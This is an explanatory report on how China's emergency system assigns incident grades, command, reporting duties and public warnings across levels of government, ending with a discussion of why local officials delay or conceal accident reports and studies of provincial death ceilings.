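# Central and local authority over emergencies in China: who escalates, who commands, who may warn, and how this applies to AI incidents

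## The levels of government and the rules that govern emergencies in China

China's emergency management system consists of the laws, plans and offices the state uses to prepare for and respond to natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and public disorder. Local governments handle most events, and the central leadership reserves the most serious decisions for itself. When something goes wrong in a Chinese city, the practical questions are who may declare it serious and who may say so in public.

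Usually the local government does both, at least at first. But it has to grade the event by standards from the State Council (China's cabinet, headed by the premier) or a ministry. It also works under a Party committee, and its specialist bureaus answer to ministries in Beijing as well as to the mayor. An official who spots a danger early therefore has several superiors who may want different things.

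Most of the general rules are in the Emergency Response Law and the National Emergency Plan. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, passed the law in 2007 and revised it on 28 June 2024, and the revised version took effect on 1 November 2024. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the plan in February 2025.

### Levels of government

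The levels of government below the centre are, in descending order, provinces, prefecture-level cities, counties (including urban districts), and townships or, in cities, street offices. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing rank as provinces, so a district of Beijing has one government between itself and the centre, while a district of Hangzhou has two. This difference matters because reports normally go up one level at a time.

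County governments have the main responsibility for handling emergencies. Under Article 17 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), the county government "shall be responsible for the emergency response management within its administrative region". Under this principle of territorial responsibility, the government of the place where an event occurs handles it first. If the county cannot bring the harm under control, it tells a higher government, which then takes over. If an event crosses a boundary, the governments above the affected areas share responsibility or a common superior takes it. Townships must assign staff to emergency work, and residents' and villagers' committees, which are not formally governments, assist. The one large exception is any type of emergency that another statute or a State Council regulation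 assigns to a central ministry, in which case the ministry is in charge and local governments cooperate.

Each of these governments has a parallel Party committee, whose secretary outranks the governor, mayor or county head. Someone who read only the law could miss how much this matters, because Article 4 sets out Party leadership as a principle but the later articles on command deal with governments. According to the plan's main contents, published by Xinhua as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, Party committees and governments hold most duties jointly, and the top officials of both lead the local emergency command. The law and the plan also differ at the national level. Article 19 of the law says the State Council decides on the response to especially serious emergencies "under the leadership of the Premier". Under the plan, the State Council makes that decision with the Party's central leadership,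 which outranks it.

Local bureaus also answer to two authorities. A county health bureau belongs to the county government, but it is also the lowest level of a hierarchy that runs through the city and provincial health commissions to Beijing. Political scientists call this double subordination. In Chinese, a ministry's vertical lines are called *tiao* and the horizontal blocks of territory are called *kuai*, as an article on Covid-19 in The Diplomat (2022) explains.

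The ministry's line is the weaker of the two. Under Article 21, higher departments guide and assist lower ones, and guidance (*zhidao*) is weaker than leadership. *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei 2024), which compares the revision's two drafts with the final text, shows that even the duty to pass information up this line was added late. The December 2021 draft required a department only to inform its sister departments in the same government. The December 2023 draft also required it to report to the department above.

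State security is an example of truly vertical control. *The Power Vertical* (Schwarck 2024) describes how reforms that began in 2016–2017 gave the Ministry of State Security control over its local bureaus' personnel, budgets and oversight, and removed those bureaus from the control of local Party committees. Ordinary health and emergency bureaus have had no such reform. If a bureau's ministry wants an alarm raised and the local leadership doesn't, the people who control the bureau's appointments and money mostly favor keeping quiet.

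At national level, each type of emergency has a lead department, the ministry or agency that coordinates the response. The Ministry of Emergency Management, created in the 2018 reorganisation of Party and state, coordinates the response to natural disasters and workplace accidents. It also took over supervision of emergency plans from the State Council's own office, according to a ministry official in the Xuancheng Petition Bureau's *《突发事件应急预案管理办法》解读* (2024). The National Health Commission, the health ministry, handles health emergencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, handles cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents. The plan lists the CAC under its Party name, the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, but they are the same organisation. Ministries and provinces hold the same rank, so none of these bodies can simply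 give orders to a provincial governor.

### Laws and plans

The Legislation Law ranks China's legal norms, as NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains. Statutes rank above State Council regulations, which rank above the rules of ministries and local governments. Emergency plans are administrative documents outside this ranking. The State Council General Office's *国务院办公厅关于印发《突发事件应急预案管理办法》的通知* (2024), the measures on managing emergency plans, sets out a separate hierarchy for them.

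| Document | Who approves it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | NPC Standing Committee | Duties, powers and penalties for emergencies in general |
| National Emergency Plan | Central Committee and State Council | Who leads, commands, reports and informs the public, in outline |
| Special plans | State Council, after the emergency ministry has checked the fit with other plans | One type of event that involves several departments: grading standards, response levels, reporting |
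| Departmental plans | The ministry concerned | That ministry's own field and tasks |
| Local plans | For the overall plan, the local Party committee and government | The same matters within a province, city or county, with more operational detail lower down |

Each plan has to conform to the laws and to the plans above it. For example, China CDC's *国家突发公共卫生事件应急预案* (2006), the national special plan for public health emergencies, cites four statutes, two State Council regulations and the overall national plan of the time as its basis.

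If the infectious disease law or a similar law has a rule for a health emergency, that rule applies, and the more general Emergency Response Law only fills the gaps. Huang Ming, a vice-chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, explained in a December 2023 report that special law takes precedence over general law, and that in practice the overlaps mainly concerned public health. The official gazette prints the report alongside the speech by Tang (2024), *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明*.

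Most importantly, a plan can give orders to Party bodies, which the law does not do. The legislature sets duties for governments, companies and citizens, while the Central Committee can use a plan to tell Party secretaries to report an event or take charge of it. The plan also names the lead departments and sets working deadlines, such as a first press conference within 24 hours in ordinary circumstances. None of these provisions is in the law, and the leadership can change them without going through the legislature.

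The law can punish those outside government. If a company fails to take the required precautions and this leads to an emergency of the third grade or worse, it faces closure, the loss of its licences and a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to one million in especially grave cases. The power to requisition property and the penalties for spreading false information also come from statute. Officials who neglect the plan are held accountable under existing laws and the Party's internal rules, so a mayor with a career to protect may well fear breaching the plan more than breaching the law.

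A city's legislature can challenge its government for using an ordinary document to create new obligations. Changhao (2024), in *June 2024*, a newsletter on the national legislature, describes a case in Puyang, Henan province. After a run of gas explosions around the country, the city government issued a document that required all gas users to install a particular kind of pipe and let utilities cut off those who broke the rules. The city's legislature found that the government had probably broken State Council regulations by turning a recommendation into a duty, and had unlawfully skipped the steps required before a disconnection. The government backed down. A local emergency plan has much the same standing as the Puyang document, but no city legislature could challenge the national plan, because the Central Committee issued it.

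The distinction between law and plan has also become less clear. Since the revision, Article 72 has required a government responding to an emergency to follow emergency plans as well as laws, regulations and rules. Wei's comparison shows that the 2021 draft did not include plans in that list. Under Article 98, a company that refuses a lawful order can face penalties. A government can thus turn a measure in a plan into a binding order to a private firm, provided it has the legal power to give that order.

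Governments must publish their plans within 20 working days of issue, but they may keep sensitive ones secret or release a shortened version. The National Emergency Plan is public only as "main contents", so it may have unpublished parts.

### Four kinds of emergency, four phases

In Article 2 of the law an emergency is an event that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious social harm, and calls for emergency measures. It must also fall into one of four kinds, which the plan fills in with examples:

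- natural disasters, such as floods, earthquakes and forest fires
- accidents, from mine and factory accidents to oil spills and nuclear accidents, and also cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents
- public health emergencies, such as epidemics, mass poisonings and unsafe food or drugs
- public security emergencies, such as terrorism, mass protest and financial disturbances

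Real events do not always fit one category, and the plan's drafters conceded that one kind of emergency often sets off another. The category still affects how an event is handled, because the law's four colours of public warning and four grades of severity cover only natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies. For a public security emergency, Article 69 requires local governments to report upward, but no matching article covers warning the public. Cyber incidents count as accidents, and this matters because an official who files an event under public security instead puts it under rules that require reporting to superiors but have no matching requirement to warn the public.

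The law also divides emergency work into four phases, with a chapter for each. In the first, prevention and preparation, counties survey and register local hazards, and every organisation must check its own. In the second, monitoring and warning, counties keep information reporters in neighbourhoods and villages, and governments assess the information they receive and issue alerts. The third, response, covers rescue, closures, controls on movement and other emergency powers. In the last, recovery, the government that led the response restores services, establishes what caused the event and reports its findings to the level above. The phases overlap in practice, so a government may warn one district while it evacuates another.

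### From SARS to the 2024 revision

China's emergency system grew out of the epidemic of SARS, a new respiratory disease that appeared in Guangdong province in late 2002. Officials concealed the epidemic and played it down until April 2003, when the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. The next month, State Council departments set up a group to draft an emergency law, according to Hainan University's *《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》宣传要点*, a set of official talking points on the statute. The group studied the laws of more than ten countries, including the United States, Russia and Japan.

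The Emergency Response Law was first drafted as a "State of Emergency" law, according to *NPCSC To Examine a Draft Emergency Response Law in June* (2006) by CECC, the US Congress's commission on China. The new name reflects a narrower scope, since the finished law deals with emergencies that ordinary government can handle. A single article covers a true state of emergency, for events that ordinary measures cannot contain, and leaves the decision to declare one to the NPC Standing Committee or the State Council. Neither declared one during Covid-19.

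The State Council unveiled the first national emergency plan in January 2006, after a string of mine accidents, bird flu cases and contaminated drinking water, as China Daily's *Emergency response guidelines announced* (2006) reported. A draft emergency law reached the legislature that June and caused a row because media outlets could have faced fines of up to 100,000 yuan for reporting on emergencies "without authorization". Sun (2006), in *Law 'will ensure accurate info'*, quoted a State Council legal official, Wang Yongqing, who defended the clause as a way to ensure accurate information, which local governments were to provide. That was hard to believe after SARS, and the clause had been removed by the time the legislature passed the law on 30 August 2007.

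After Covid-19 began in Wuhan in December 2019, the legislature returned to the 2007 law, putting it on a special list of laws to revise in April 2020, Changhao notes. The first draft of the revision, in December 2021, had 104 articles, 34 more than the old law, according to China Daily's *Emergency response to get update of systems* (2021). When Tang Yijun, then justice minister, presented the draft, he credited the 2007 law with helping to beat the epidemic, then listed six faults in the system. The second was that weak rules on reporting and releasing information had made both slower and less accurate. He did not mention Wuhan. The draft proposed online reporting directly to higher levels and a ban on telling others to delay or falsify reports. It also added limits on movement and "closed management", the milder name for lockdown, to the list of emergency measures.

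The second draft came two years after the first, in December 2023. Its additions included a national platform for issuing warnings, described in Xinhua's *China mulls enhancing early warning for emergencies through legislation* (2023), and a rule that special laws take precedence. The earlier worry about the press also returned. Dang's *China’s emergency law amendment may curb media reporting on disasters and accidents* reported experts' fears that a ban on false information would restrict coverage.

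Legislators made the last changes in June 2024. They dropped an article on state secrets that had been in both drafts, though the secrecy law still applies. They also softened the clause on punishing officials. Whoever disciplines an official for a late report or a mishandled response must now consider the causes of the event, its consequences, how the official handled it and how far the official was at fault. The committee said it made this change so that officials who have to decide quickly would dare to act.

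## How incidents, warnings and responses are graded

When a chemical plant explodes, the county government has to judge how bad the accident is, whether more harm is coming, and how many of its own people and powers to commit. China has a separate four-step scale for each judgment: the incident grade for the event itself, the warning level for a danger that has not yet arrived, and the response level for what a government does about either. The scales are easy to confuse because officials call the steps on all three *ji*, and English news reports tend to call them all "levels". A red warning can end without an incident, for example if a typhoon turns back out to sea.

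| | Incident grade | Warning level | Response level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The harm an event does and how far it reaches | How urgent a coming danger is, how it is developing and what harm it may do | How much of the emergency machinery a government switches on |
| Steps | Especially serious, serious, relatively serious, ordinary | Red, orange, yellow, blue | I to IV |
| Who sets the thresholds | The State Council or a department it names | The State Council or a department it names | The State Council or a department it names; governments and departments then fix levels in their own plans |
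| Who applies them | The authorities handling the event, on a first assessment | Local governments from the county up | The Party committee, government or department that starts the response |
| What follows | Who hears of the event, who commands, who investigates, and some penalties | Monitoring and advice; at orange and red also evacuation and closures | Staff, supplies and emergency powers, for a stated period |

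Article 3 of the Emergency Response Law grades incidents by their social harm, reach and similar factors. It leaves the grading standards to the State Council or a department the Council names, so provinces and cities do not set them. The National Emergency Plan uses these standards as the basis for reporting an event and for deciding which tier of government handles it. The four grades do not cover public security emergencies, for which the plan refers to separate rules without naming them.

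A warning level is based on a forecast and exists only for emergencies that officials can foresee. At blue and yellow, the local government activates its emergency plan, steps up monitoring and publishes forecasts and advice. It also has experts regularly estimate how likely the event is and what incident grade it might reach, which links the warning scale to the incident scale. At orange and red, the local government can put rescue teams on standby, evacuate people and close places at risk. The government that issued the warning must change the colour as the danger changes and lift the warning at once when the facts show that the danger has passed.

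Response levels leave more room for local choice. Wei's comparison of the drafts shows that both would have had the State Council set the thresholds for the top two grades of emergency, and a department it named set those for the lower two. The final Article 71 instead requires all governments at or above county level, and their departments, to set response levels in their own plans. A flood that swamps a single county could therefore justify level I there, level III in the province and no national response. The 2021 draft based the level on the degree of harm, while the later texts base it on the harm an event may cause.

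Article 72 requires a government that starts a response to state the response's level, its expected duration and the measures the government will take. Under the plan, authorities start a response immediately if an emergency has happened or if they judge that one is about to.

### Thresholds in numbers

The State Council's 2007 regulations on reporting and investigating workplace accidents (*生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例*) set the thresholds for these accidents. The State Council has issued similar regulations for forest fires and for geological disasters such as landslides. The Nanyang Emergency Management Bureau's 2022 collection of emergency legislation (*应急管理法律法规选编*) includes both.

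| Grade | Workplace accident | Forest fire | Geological disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | 30 or more deaths, 100 or more serious injuries, or direct losses of at least 100 million yuan | 30 or more deaths, 100 or more serious injuries, or at least 1,000 hectares of forest | 30 or more deaths, or losses of at least 10 million yuan |
| Serious | 10–29 deaths, 50–99 serious injuries, or at least 50 million yuan | 10–29 deaths, 50–99 serious injuries, or at least 100 hectares | 10–29 deaths, or at least 5 million yuan |
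| Relatively serious | 3–9 deaths, 10–49 serious injuries, or at least 10 million yuan | 3–9 deaths, 10–49 serious injuries, or at least 1 hectare | 3–9 deaths, or at least 1 million yuan |
| Ordinary | Anything below that | Anything below that | Anything below that |

An event needs to meet only one of the tests for its grade. A factory fire that kills nobody but destroys 100 million yuan of property is graded especially serious. Each band includes its lower figure, so a tenth death raises an accident from relatively serious to serious.

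The death thresholds are the same in all three fields, but the money thresholds are not. A landslide causing 10 million yuan of damage is in the top grade (which the geological regulations call "extra-large"), while a factory accident with the same loss is only in the third. Superiors can use a grade to see how an event ranks among others of its kind, but it is a poor guide to whether a landslide is worse than a factory fire.

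Few accidents are graded near the top of the scale. China had more than 19,800 workplace accidents in 2025, with over 18,000 deaths (Jiang 2026, *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025*). Only nine were "major" accidents, and these killed 129 people, about 14 per accident. Nearly all workplace deaths therefore happen in accidents small enough for a county or city to handle.

### Central thresholds, local counts

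Because the central government sets the thresholds, local officials cannot argue over them. A mayor cannot classify an accident with eight deaths as ordinary, for example. Common thresholds also let officials in Beijing compare a report from Shanxi with one from Fujian. They can also help an honest official, who can tell a reluctant boss that the death toll determines the grade.

Local officials keep control over the facts. They produce the first count of the dead and decide first whether a collapsed hillside at a quarry was a workplace accident or a landslide. Anyone who wants a lower grade has a reason to understate the death toll, especially when it is close to 3, 10 or 30. At the centre, the Ministry of Emergency Management recently issued mandatory standards for investigating workplace accidents and calculating direct economic losses, according to *Further strengthening standard-led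 safeguards, four mandatory national standards* (2026), a notice on a chemical industry site.

Central leaders can step in even when an incident falls below their own thresholds. On 10 September 2026 a fire on a foreign cargo ship killed 25 people and injured five at a state-owned shipyard in Qingdao, where the ship was under repair. This was a serious accident, five deaths short of the top grade, and the provincial government of Shandong would normally have investigated it. Instead the State Council formed the investigation team itself, following instructions from Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang, according to Xinhua's *国务院对中国船舶集团青岛北海造船有限公司“9·10”重大火灾事故提级调查* (2026). Officials call this "raising the level" of an investigation, but the accident's grade did not change.

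Three months later a fire in a motorway tunnel in Fujian killed at least 26 people, one more than in Qingdao. The office of the State Council's Work Safety Commission took the lighter step of overseeing the investigation, according to People's Daily's *State Council to oversee probe into east China's deadly tunnel fire* (2026). The death toll cannot explain the difference. The Qingdao fire involved a foreign ship and a company owned by the central government, and either fact may have mattered, since the Foreign Ministry and the state assets regulator both joined the team investigating it. Local officials therefore cannot rely on a death toll below 30 to prevent the central government from intervening.

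### A new scale for archives

In September 2026 the National Archives Administration, the central agency in charge of state records, issued a plan with a new four-grade scale for accidents that damage or destroy archives. Archives had previously worked under the emergency rules in the agency's *档案工作突发事件应急处置管理办法* (2008). The new plan is the agency's first at national level and the first to put numbers on the four grades, according to Xinhua's *国家档案局印发预案规范档案安全事故应急处置工作* (2026).

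The agency's basic method is to count the damaged or lost records, with different thresholds for records of different value. This works for a large archive, but a small one could lose everything it holds and still fall short of a national threshold, so the agency added a test based on the share of holdings lost. It said the test was meant to make small archives take responsibility.

Neither test accounts for a single irreplaceable document, so the plan lets the agency rate an accident serious or especially serious regardless of quantity, according to CCTV News's *《档案安全事故应急预案》出台 首次量化档案安全事故等级* (2026). This applies if the records are extremely precious and of special importance to the Party and the state, or if their loss has caused major social impact and serious social harm.

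Only the national agency can raise the grade. A city archive that wants its superiors to take a small loss seriously has to persuade the agency, which can also overrule an archive that plays a loss down. The grade also affects who investigates. The national agency organises or joins the investigation of any especially serious accident, and of any accident at an institution of provincial rank or above. Provincial archives authorities do the same for serious accidents.

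Other central bodies have their own grading scales for their fields. For instance, the industry ministry's *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2024) sets four grades for data security incidents.

### From 8 deaths to 31

Suppose an explosion destroys a chemical plant in a county that belongs to a prefecture-level city. Rescuers first find 8 bodies, and 23 workers are missing. Over the next week they find the missing workers dead, which brings the death toll to 31.

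| | At 8 deaths | At 31 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Incident grade | Relatively serious | Especially serious |
| Command | The city's Party committee and government | In principle the province's Party committee and government, with the central leadership making the main decisions |
| Investigation | The city government | The State Council, or a department with central authorisation |

Command and investigation both pass to the province when deaths reach ten. When deaths reach thirty, the investigation moves to Beijing, but command normally stays with the province because the plan puts provinces in charge at both of the top two grades.

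If an accident kills 8 people, the city government investigates it, even though the city's own bureaus were supposed to prevent it, but if 31 die, outsiders investigate the city as well as the company. After a gas explosion killed at least 82 people at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi in May 2026, the State Council formed an investigation team led by the emergency management minister. The Beijing News' *国务院成立山西留神峪煤矿“5·22”特别重大瓦斯爆炸事故调查组* (2026) reported that the team was to establish the responsibility of local government and industry regulators as well as the mine's. The team held its first full meeting five days after the explosion.

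Under the 2007 regulations, a change in the number of casualties can alter an accident's grade only if it occurs within 30 days of the accident, or within seven days for a road accident or a fire. A worker from the chemical plant who dies in hospital on day 20 counts towards the grade, but one who dies on day 40 does not. If the new total puts the accident within a higher government's range, that government may form a new team.

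The tests for injuries and losses could have raised the grade sooner. Sixty serious injuries would have made the explosion a serious accident even with 8 deaths. Direct losses of 100 million yuan would have made it especially serious, although nobody is likely to have a reliable loss figure on the first day.

Under the 2007 regulations, the 23 missing workers do not count as deaths until someone establishes that they are dead. An older national plan for workplace disasters, *国家安全生产事故灾难应急预案*, applied once an accident left 30 people dead or missing, endangered 30 lives, or forced 100,000 people to move. That plan would have covered the explosion from the first hour.

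### Harm that is still growing

Grading by deaths suits a mine explosion, where most of the harm happens within minutes and officials then establish its extent. It suits an epidemic or a slow toxic leak much less well. If a disease has killed one person and the death toll doubles every three days, the toll reaches 3 around day 5, 10 around day 10 and 30 around day 15. Under the workplace thresholds, the province would take command on day 10 and the event would enter the top grade on day 15. Each grade would be accurate when assigned but of little use for stopping the disease early.

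The workplace scale counts actual deaths and leaves out expected ones. An event with a one-in-ten chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected toll of 1,000, but if it has killed nobody yet, it ranks below a scaffolding collapse that killed three.

Some scales are meant to allow for incidents that may grow. The 2006 national plan for public health emergencies puts a new infectious disease in the top grade once it shows a tendency to spread, with no minimum number of cases. But someone still has to establish that the disease is new and spreading, and both points are in doubt in the first days.

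Warning levels are supposed to cover future harm. They work best where forecasters have long records and agreed measurements, as with rain or rivers. For a new kind of event, there may be no thresholds to apply.

One of the National Emergency Plan's two remedies is a reporting rule. If an event may develop into a serious or especially serious one, local authorities must report it immediately, whatever its current grade. For example, if two people die of an unknown illness and the outbreak may become serious, the city must tell the province without waiting for ten deaths. Article 62 of the law has a similar rule that applies before anything has happened. A local government that thinks a serious event is possible must report to its superior at once and alert neighbouring areas that may be affected. The work safety regulator's reporting rules, *生产安全事故信息报告和处置办法*, also cover major near-accidents,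 which a company must report to the county within an hour of its manager hearing of them.

This remedy is hard to enforce because the word "may" requires officials to predict how an incident will develop. A superior can prove that an official lied by reporting 2 deaths instead of 12, but an official who judged that an outbreak would stay small may simply have been wrong, and the plan has no numerical test to settle the matter. The penalties don't help much either, because under Article 95 officials face discipline for late or false reports only if these had consequences, so someone who keeps quiet about a danger that then fades has little to fear.

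The plan's other remedy is to require authorities to raise the response level "decisively" for extreme events that are unlikely, high-risk and out of the ordinary. They do not have to regrade the event first, so a city could go to level I over something that has not killed anyone. This comes closest to dealing with the one-in-ten case, because officials can act on the size of the danger without waiting to count the harm.

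This is also a lot to ask of a local leader. The plan does not define how unlikely or how dangerous an event has to be. Article 10 of the law requires measures to be proportionate to the harm an event may cause, and officials who have a choice of measures must take the one that best protects people's rights. A mayor who closes half a city over a danger that never materialises will have to explain visible disruption with only an estimate to justify it. The mayor can point out that the law refers to possible harm, but superiors will judge the estimate knowing the outcome.

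Neither remedy changes the incident grade. The archives agency's clause does, but only after records have been lost or damaged. A county leader who reports early and responds forcefully may therefore still be handling an incident graded as ordinary, and the county remains in command until the count rises or a higher authority steps in.

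## How reports travel upward and why local officials delay them

A provincial government can step in only once it knows about an emergency, and it usually learns of one from the county or city where it happened. The local leaders who report an emergency may lose their jobs over it, and much of China's law on reporting is meant to make them report it anyway.

### From the factory to the State Council

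In the earlier example of the chemical plant explosion, with 8 workers dead and 23 missing, Article 78 of the Emergency Response Law requires the company to start rescuing people and report to the county government at the same time. Under Article 60, anyone else who discovers the explosion must also report it to the local government, the department in charge or a body designated to receive reports. The National Emergency Plan lists the police emergency number, 110, as one way to report.

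Under Article 17, the county must report "immediately" to the city while sending in rescuers. The city reports to the province, and the province to the State Council, under a general duty in Article 61. The emergency bureaus also report to the ministry through their own chain.

Articles 17, 64 and 69 require local officials, in almost the same terms, to report to the next level up, and allow them to skip a level "when necessary". A county, for example, could bypass the city and report to the province or higher. Article 17 covers events that have happened, Article 64 covers warnings of events that may happen, and Article 69 covers public security emergencies. Where the equipment exists, officials must also use a direct reporting system or an automatic one. A direct system sends a local report online to the national level without passing through each layer. An automatic system, such as a network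 of earthquake sensors, sends readings without anyone writing a report.

Neither the law nor the published text of the plan defines "immediately" in hours. The previous national plan, from 2006, gave local governments and ministries at most four hours to report an emergency in the top two grades.

The State Council's 2007 regulations set the time limits for reporting workplace accidents. *Where Are the Missing Dead* (Liu, 2023), a study of China's accident figures, explains that the county must be told of any accident within an hour. The county, city and provincial regulators then have up to two hours each to pass the news on. News of an ordinary accident goes as far as the city, and news of a relatively serious one goes as far as the province. Anything worse goes to the national regulator, which tells the State Council at once. If everyone uses the full time, news of these accidents takes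 seven hours to reach Beijing. The emergency ministry still cited the regulations as law at a press conference in February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Emergency Management Department* (2026).

Party and government offices follow shorter time limits. Jincheng, a coal-mining city in Shanxi, set its own in a March 2023 notice that cites provincial requirements and rules from the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council.

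| Event | What Jincheng requires | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Report to the city's Party committee and government | 1 hour |
| Relatively serious or worse, or grade unclear | Phone the city, then send a short written report | 30 minutes by phone, 1 hour in writing |
| Serious | County and township duty offices phone the province directly, then send details in writing | 30 minutes |
| City asks whether something has happened | Check and answer | 30 minutes |

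The time limit for reporting starts when the event happens, so a township that takes 40 minutes to find out about a serious accident is already late. An official who cannot yet tell the event's grade must follow the faster timetable, which removes one excuse for waiting. Officials must then send updates at least once a day for relatively serious events and every four hours for anything worse, and report any change in the number of casualties immediately. Jincheng wants the first report to be fast and later ones to be accurate, so officials do not need a final count before making the first report.

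Companies and agencies that answer to Beijing or the province must report an emergency to the local government at the same time as they report it to their own headquarters. Without this rule, a city might first learn of an explosion within its boundaries from a ministry.

The Jincheng notice is less clear about skip-level reports. One passage allows officials to report to the province first if an event is serious or worse, as long as they also tell the city. Another requires county and township duty offices to phone the province. Still, a duty officer in Jincheng can cite a written rule. The law doesn't define "when necessary", so an officer elsewhere may have to defend the decision to bypass the mayor.

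In the chemical plant case, 8 deaths make the accident "relatively serious", so the county must phone the city within 30 minutes. It has no fixed duty to phone the province until someone judges the accident "serious", which at this stage means treating some of the missing workers as probably dead. Under the plan's rule about events that may get worse, the county should report immediately, but someone there still has to make that judgment.

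National rules on disaster statistics issued in March 2024 quote a State Council regulation that allows a county's emergency bureau, when necessary, to report a natural disaster directly to the State Council if deaths or losses are in the top two grades. The bureau could then bypass both the city and the province. Until the disaster stabilises, the bureaus send casualty figures up level by level every day.

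### Old duties and new bans

Most of these duties are older than the 2024 revision. The 2007 law already required counties to report immediately, let them skip a level, and banned late, false, concealed and omitted reports. Direct and automatic reporting are new, as Changhao notes, and so are two bans in Article 61, one on telling others to delay, falsify or conceal a report and one on obstructing another person's report. Hou Xiaoguang, an official at the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, mentioned both bans when explaining the law to the press (Jiang, 2024, *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies*). The older bans were about the report itself, while the new ones also cover a boss who stops a subordinate from sending it.

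Wei's comparison also shows that people now have to report unusual signs that an emergency may be coming, a requirement added in the 2023 draft. Earlier versions covered only news of an emergency. Whoever receives such a report must check it at once or pass it to the right office.

The penalties differ for officials and companies. Article 95 provides for disciplinary sanctions only if a late or false report had consequences. These sanctions also cover officials who tell others to falsify a report or who obstruct one, and the article does not fix their severity. Article 96 fines companies for poor prevention, poor maintenance and slow rescue, but not for failing to report.

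The 2007 accident regulations set fairly precise penalties for concealing workplace accidents, whereas a mayor who conceals an emergency has to guess the penalty. A company that conceals an accident or lies about it faces a fine of one to five million yuan, and its managers can lose 60 to 100 percent of their previous year's income. Under the Criminal Law, a person with a duty to report a safety accident who delays the rescue by not reporting it or by lying about it can go to prison for up to three years, or up to seven in the worst cases.

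The revision also added a complaint channel. When Tang presented the first draft in 2021, he said the channel was meant to encourage the public to supervise governments and departments that failed in their duties. Both drafts of Article 9 gave everyone a right to complain to a higher government about a local one. The final version instead gives a right to complain to the "relevant" governments and departments, which must investigate immediately, keep the complainant's identity confidential and report back on the result. This wording covers more kinds of misconduct because it is no longer limited to local bodies and their staff, but it no longer guarantees that a complaint goes to a higher level of government than the people it is about.

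Henan province's emergency department receives work safety tip-offs through a platform and passes them to other provincial departments or to cities and counties for checking, according to 郑州晚报 (2025), a newspaper in the provincial capital. A tip about a mine that the county has been protecting could therefore be sent to that same county. People can follow their complaint online and may earn a reward, so the platform could well help to expose a dangerous workshop. But the checkers have 60 days, and longer for complicated cases, which is far too slow for an emergency that is already under way.

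### Why an official might wait

The people who decide an official's career also read that official's reports. The argument that this leads to concealment goes roughly as follows:

1. Higher governments learn of most emergencies from the officials in charge of the place where they happen.
2. Those higher governments also promote and punish the same officials, partly for the number and severity of the accidents on their watch.
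3. Reporting an accident therefore has a fairly certain cost. Hiding it has a bigger cost, but only if someone finds out.
4. An official who thinks discovery unlikely does better by keeping quiet.
5. Harsher punishment for accidents raises the cost of reporting. Unless discovery becomes more likely or the penalty for concealment also rises, more officials will keep quiet.

An official who reports an accident receives a penalty *P*. One who hides it receives *P* plus an extra penalty *C* if the accident is discovered, which happens with probability *q*, so the expected penalty is *q*(*P* + *C*). Hiding the accident therefore carries a lower expected penalty than reporting it whenever *C* is less than *P*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

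Suppose a concealed accident has a 20 percent chance of being discovered, and the career penalty for the accident itself, *P*, is 10 points. The extra penalty for concealment then has to exceed 40 points to make reporting the better choice for the official. If Beijing doubles *P* to 20, the extra penalty has to exceed 80. The extra penalty can only rise so far, because a mayor who would be dismissed for the accident can't be dismissed again for concealing it.

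Harsh punishment can also prevent accidents, because a mayor who fears one has more reason to close a dangerous mine before it explodes. Prevention and underreporting both lower the number of reported accidents, so they are hard to tell apart in the official statistics. Local officials also have reasons to report. A county that asks for help may get rescue teams and money, and once the city knows, it shares the blame for whatever happens next.

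Local officials are more tempted to delay a report than to conceal a danger outright. If, for example, seven in ten scares pass on their own, an official who waits three days to report will usually face no consequences, and in the other three cases can say that the facts were unclear.

Officials at every level face the same choice. A city mayor who receives bad news from a county has to pass it to a province that will judge the city too. If the company, county, city and province each pass on bad news nine times out of ten, and each decides independently, the State Council hears about it only 66 percent of the time. In practice, each decision depends on the others. A county head who expects the mayor to be angry may never send the report, and a mayor who has already told the province has little reason to stop a second report.

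### The death ceilings

In 2004 the central government began giving each province "death ceilings", annual limits on deaths from several types of accident. Exceeding a ceiling could hurt the responsible officials' chances of promotion. This was close to an experiment on the fifth step of the argument, because it increased the penalty for reported deaths without making hidden deaths easier to find.

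In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared reported deaths with the ceiling, using quarterly figures for each province from 2005 to 2012, published in People's Daily, and unpublished data from the work safety regulator. They found that in every category of accident, reported deaths were often just under the ceiling and rarely just over it.

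Luck should not produce such a pattern, because a province that aims for 500 deaths and gets 497 one year should get 503 in another. Officials can prevent accidents by inspecting mines, but it is easier to adjust a count than to control deaths precisely enough to finish just below a target year after year. Fisman and Wang also found that reported deaths fell further in provinces with stronger safety incentives. The ceilings may therefore have saved lives as well as distorted the figures, though some of that fall could also be distortion.

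Liu studied what happened when the ceilings were introduced, using 13,350 accidents reported between July 2000 and the end of 2005. About half of them killed one person. Liu used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in provinces exposed to the new incentive with the change elsewhere over the same years, and also interviewed 40 officials, scholars and factory managers in Shanghai and Sichuan. Liu found that reported deaths fell by 33.8 percent and reported accidents by 29.4 percent under the ceilings.

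Provincial leaders compete for promotion, so each has an interest in exposing a rival's false figures. Liu reasoned that officials would therefore report more honestly on things that rivals could easily see, and used road accidents as the test. Many people may see an overturned truck on a national highway, but a collapse inside a coal mine may have no witnesses outside the company. Liu found no clear fall in road deaths or accidents. In the other sectors, the estimates in Liu's appendix correspond to falls of about 42 percent in deaths and 41 percent in accidents.

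If the ceilings had mainly made workplaces and roads safer, one would expect some improvement on the roads too. The contrast suggests missing reports but does not prove them, because mines may have become safer while roads did not. The road estimate is also very imprecise, as the data would fit anything from a fall of almost half in road deaths to a several-fold rise. When Liu repeated the analysis by month instead of by year, the effect on total deaths nearly vanished, though about a fifth of the monthly data was missing.

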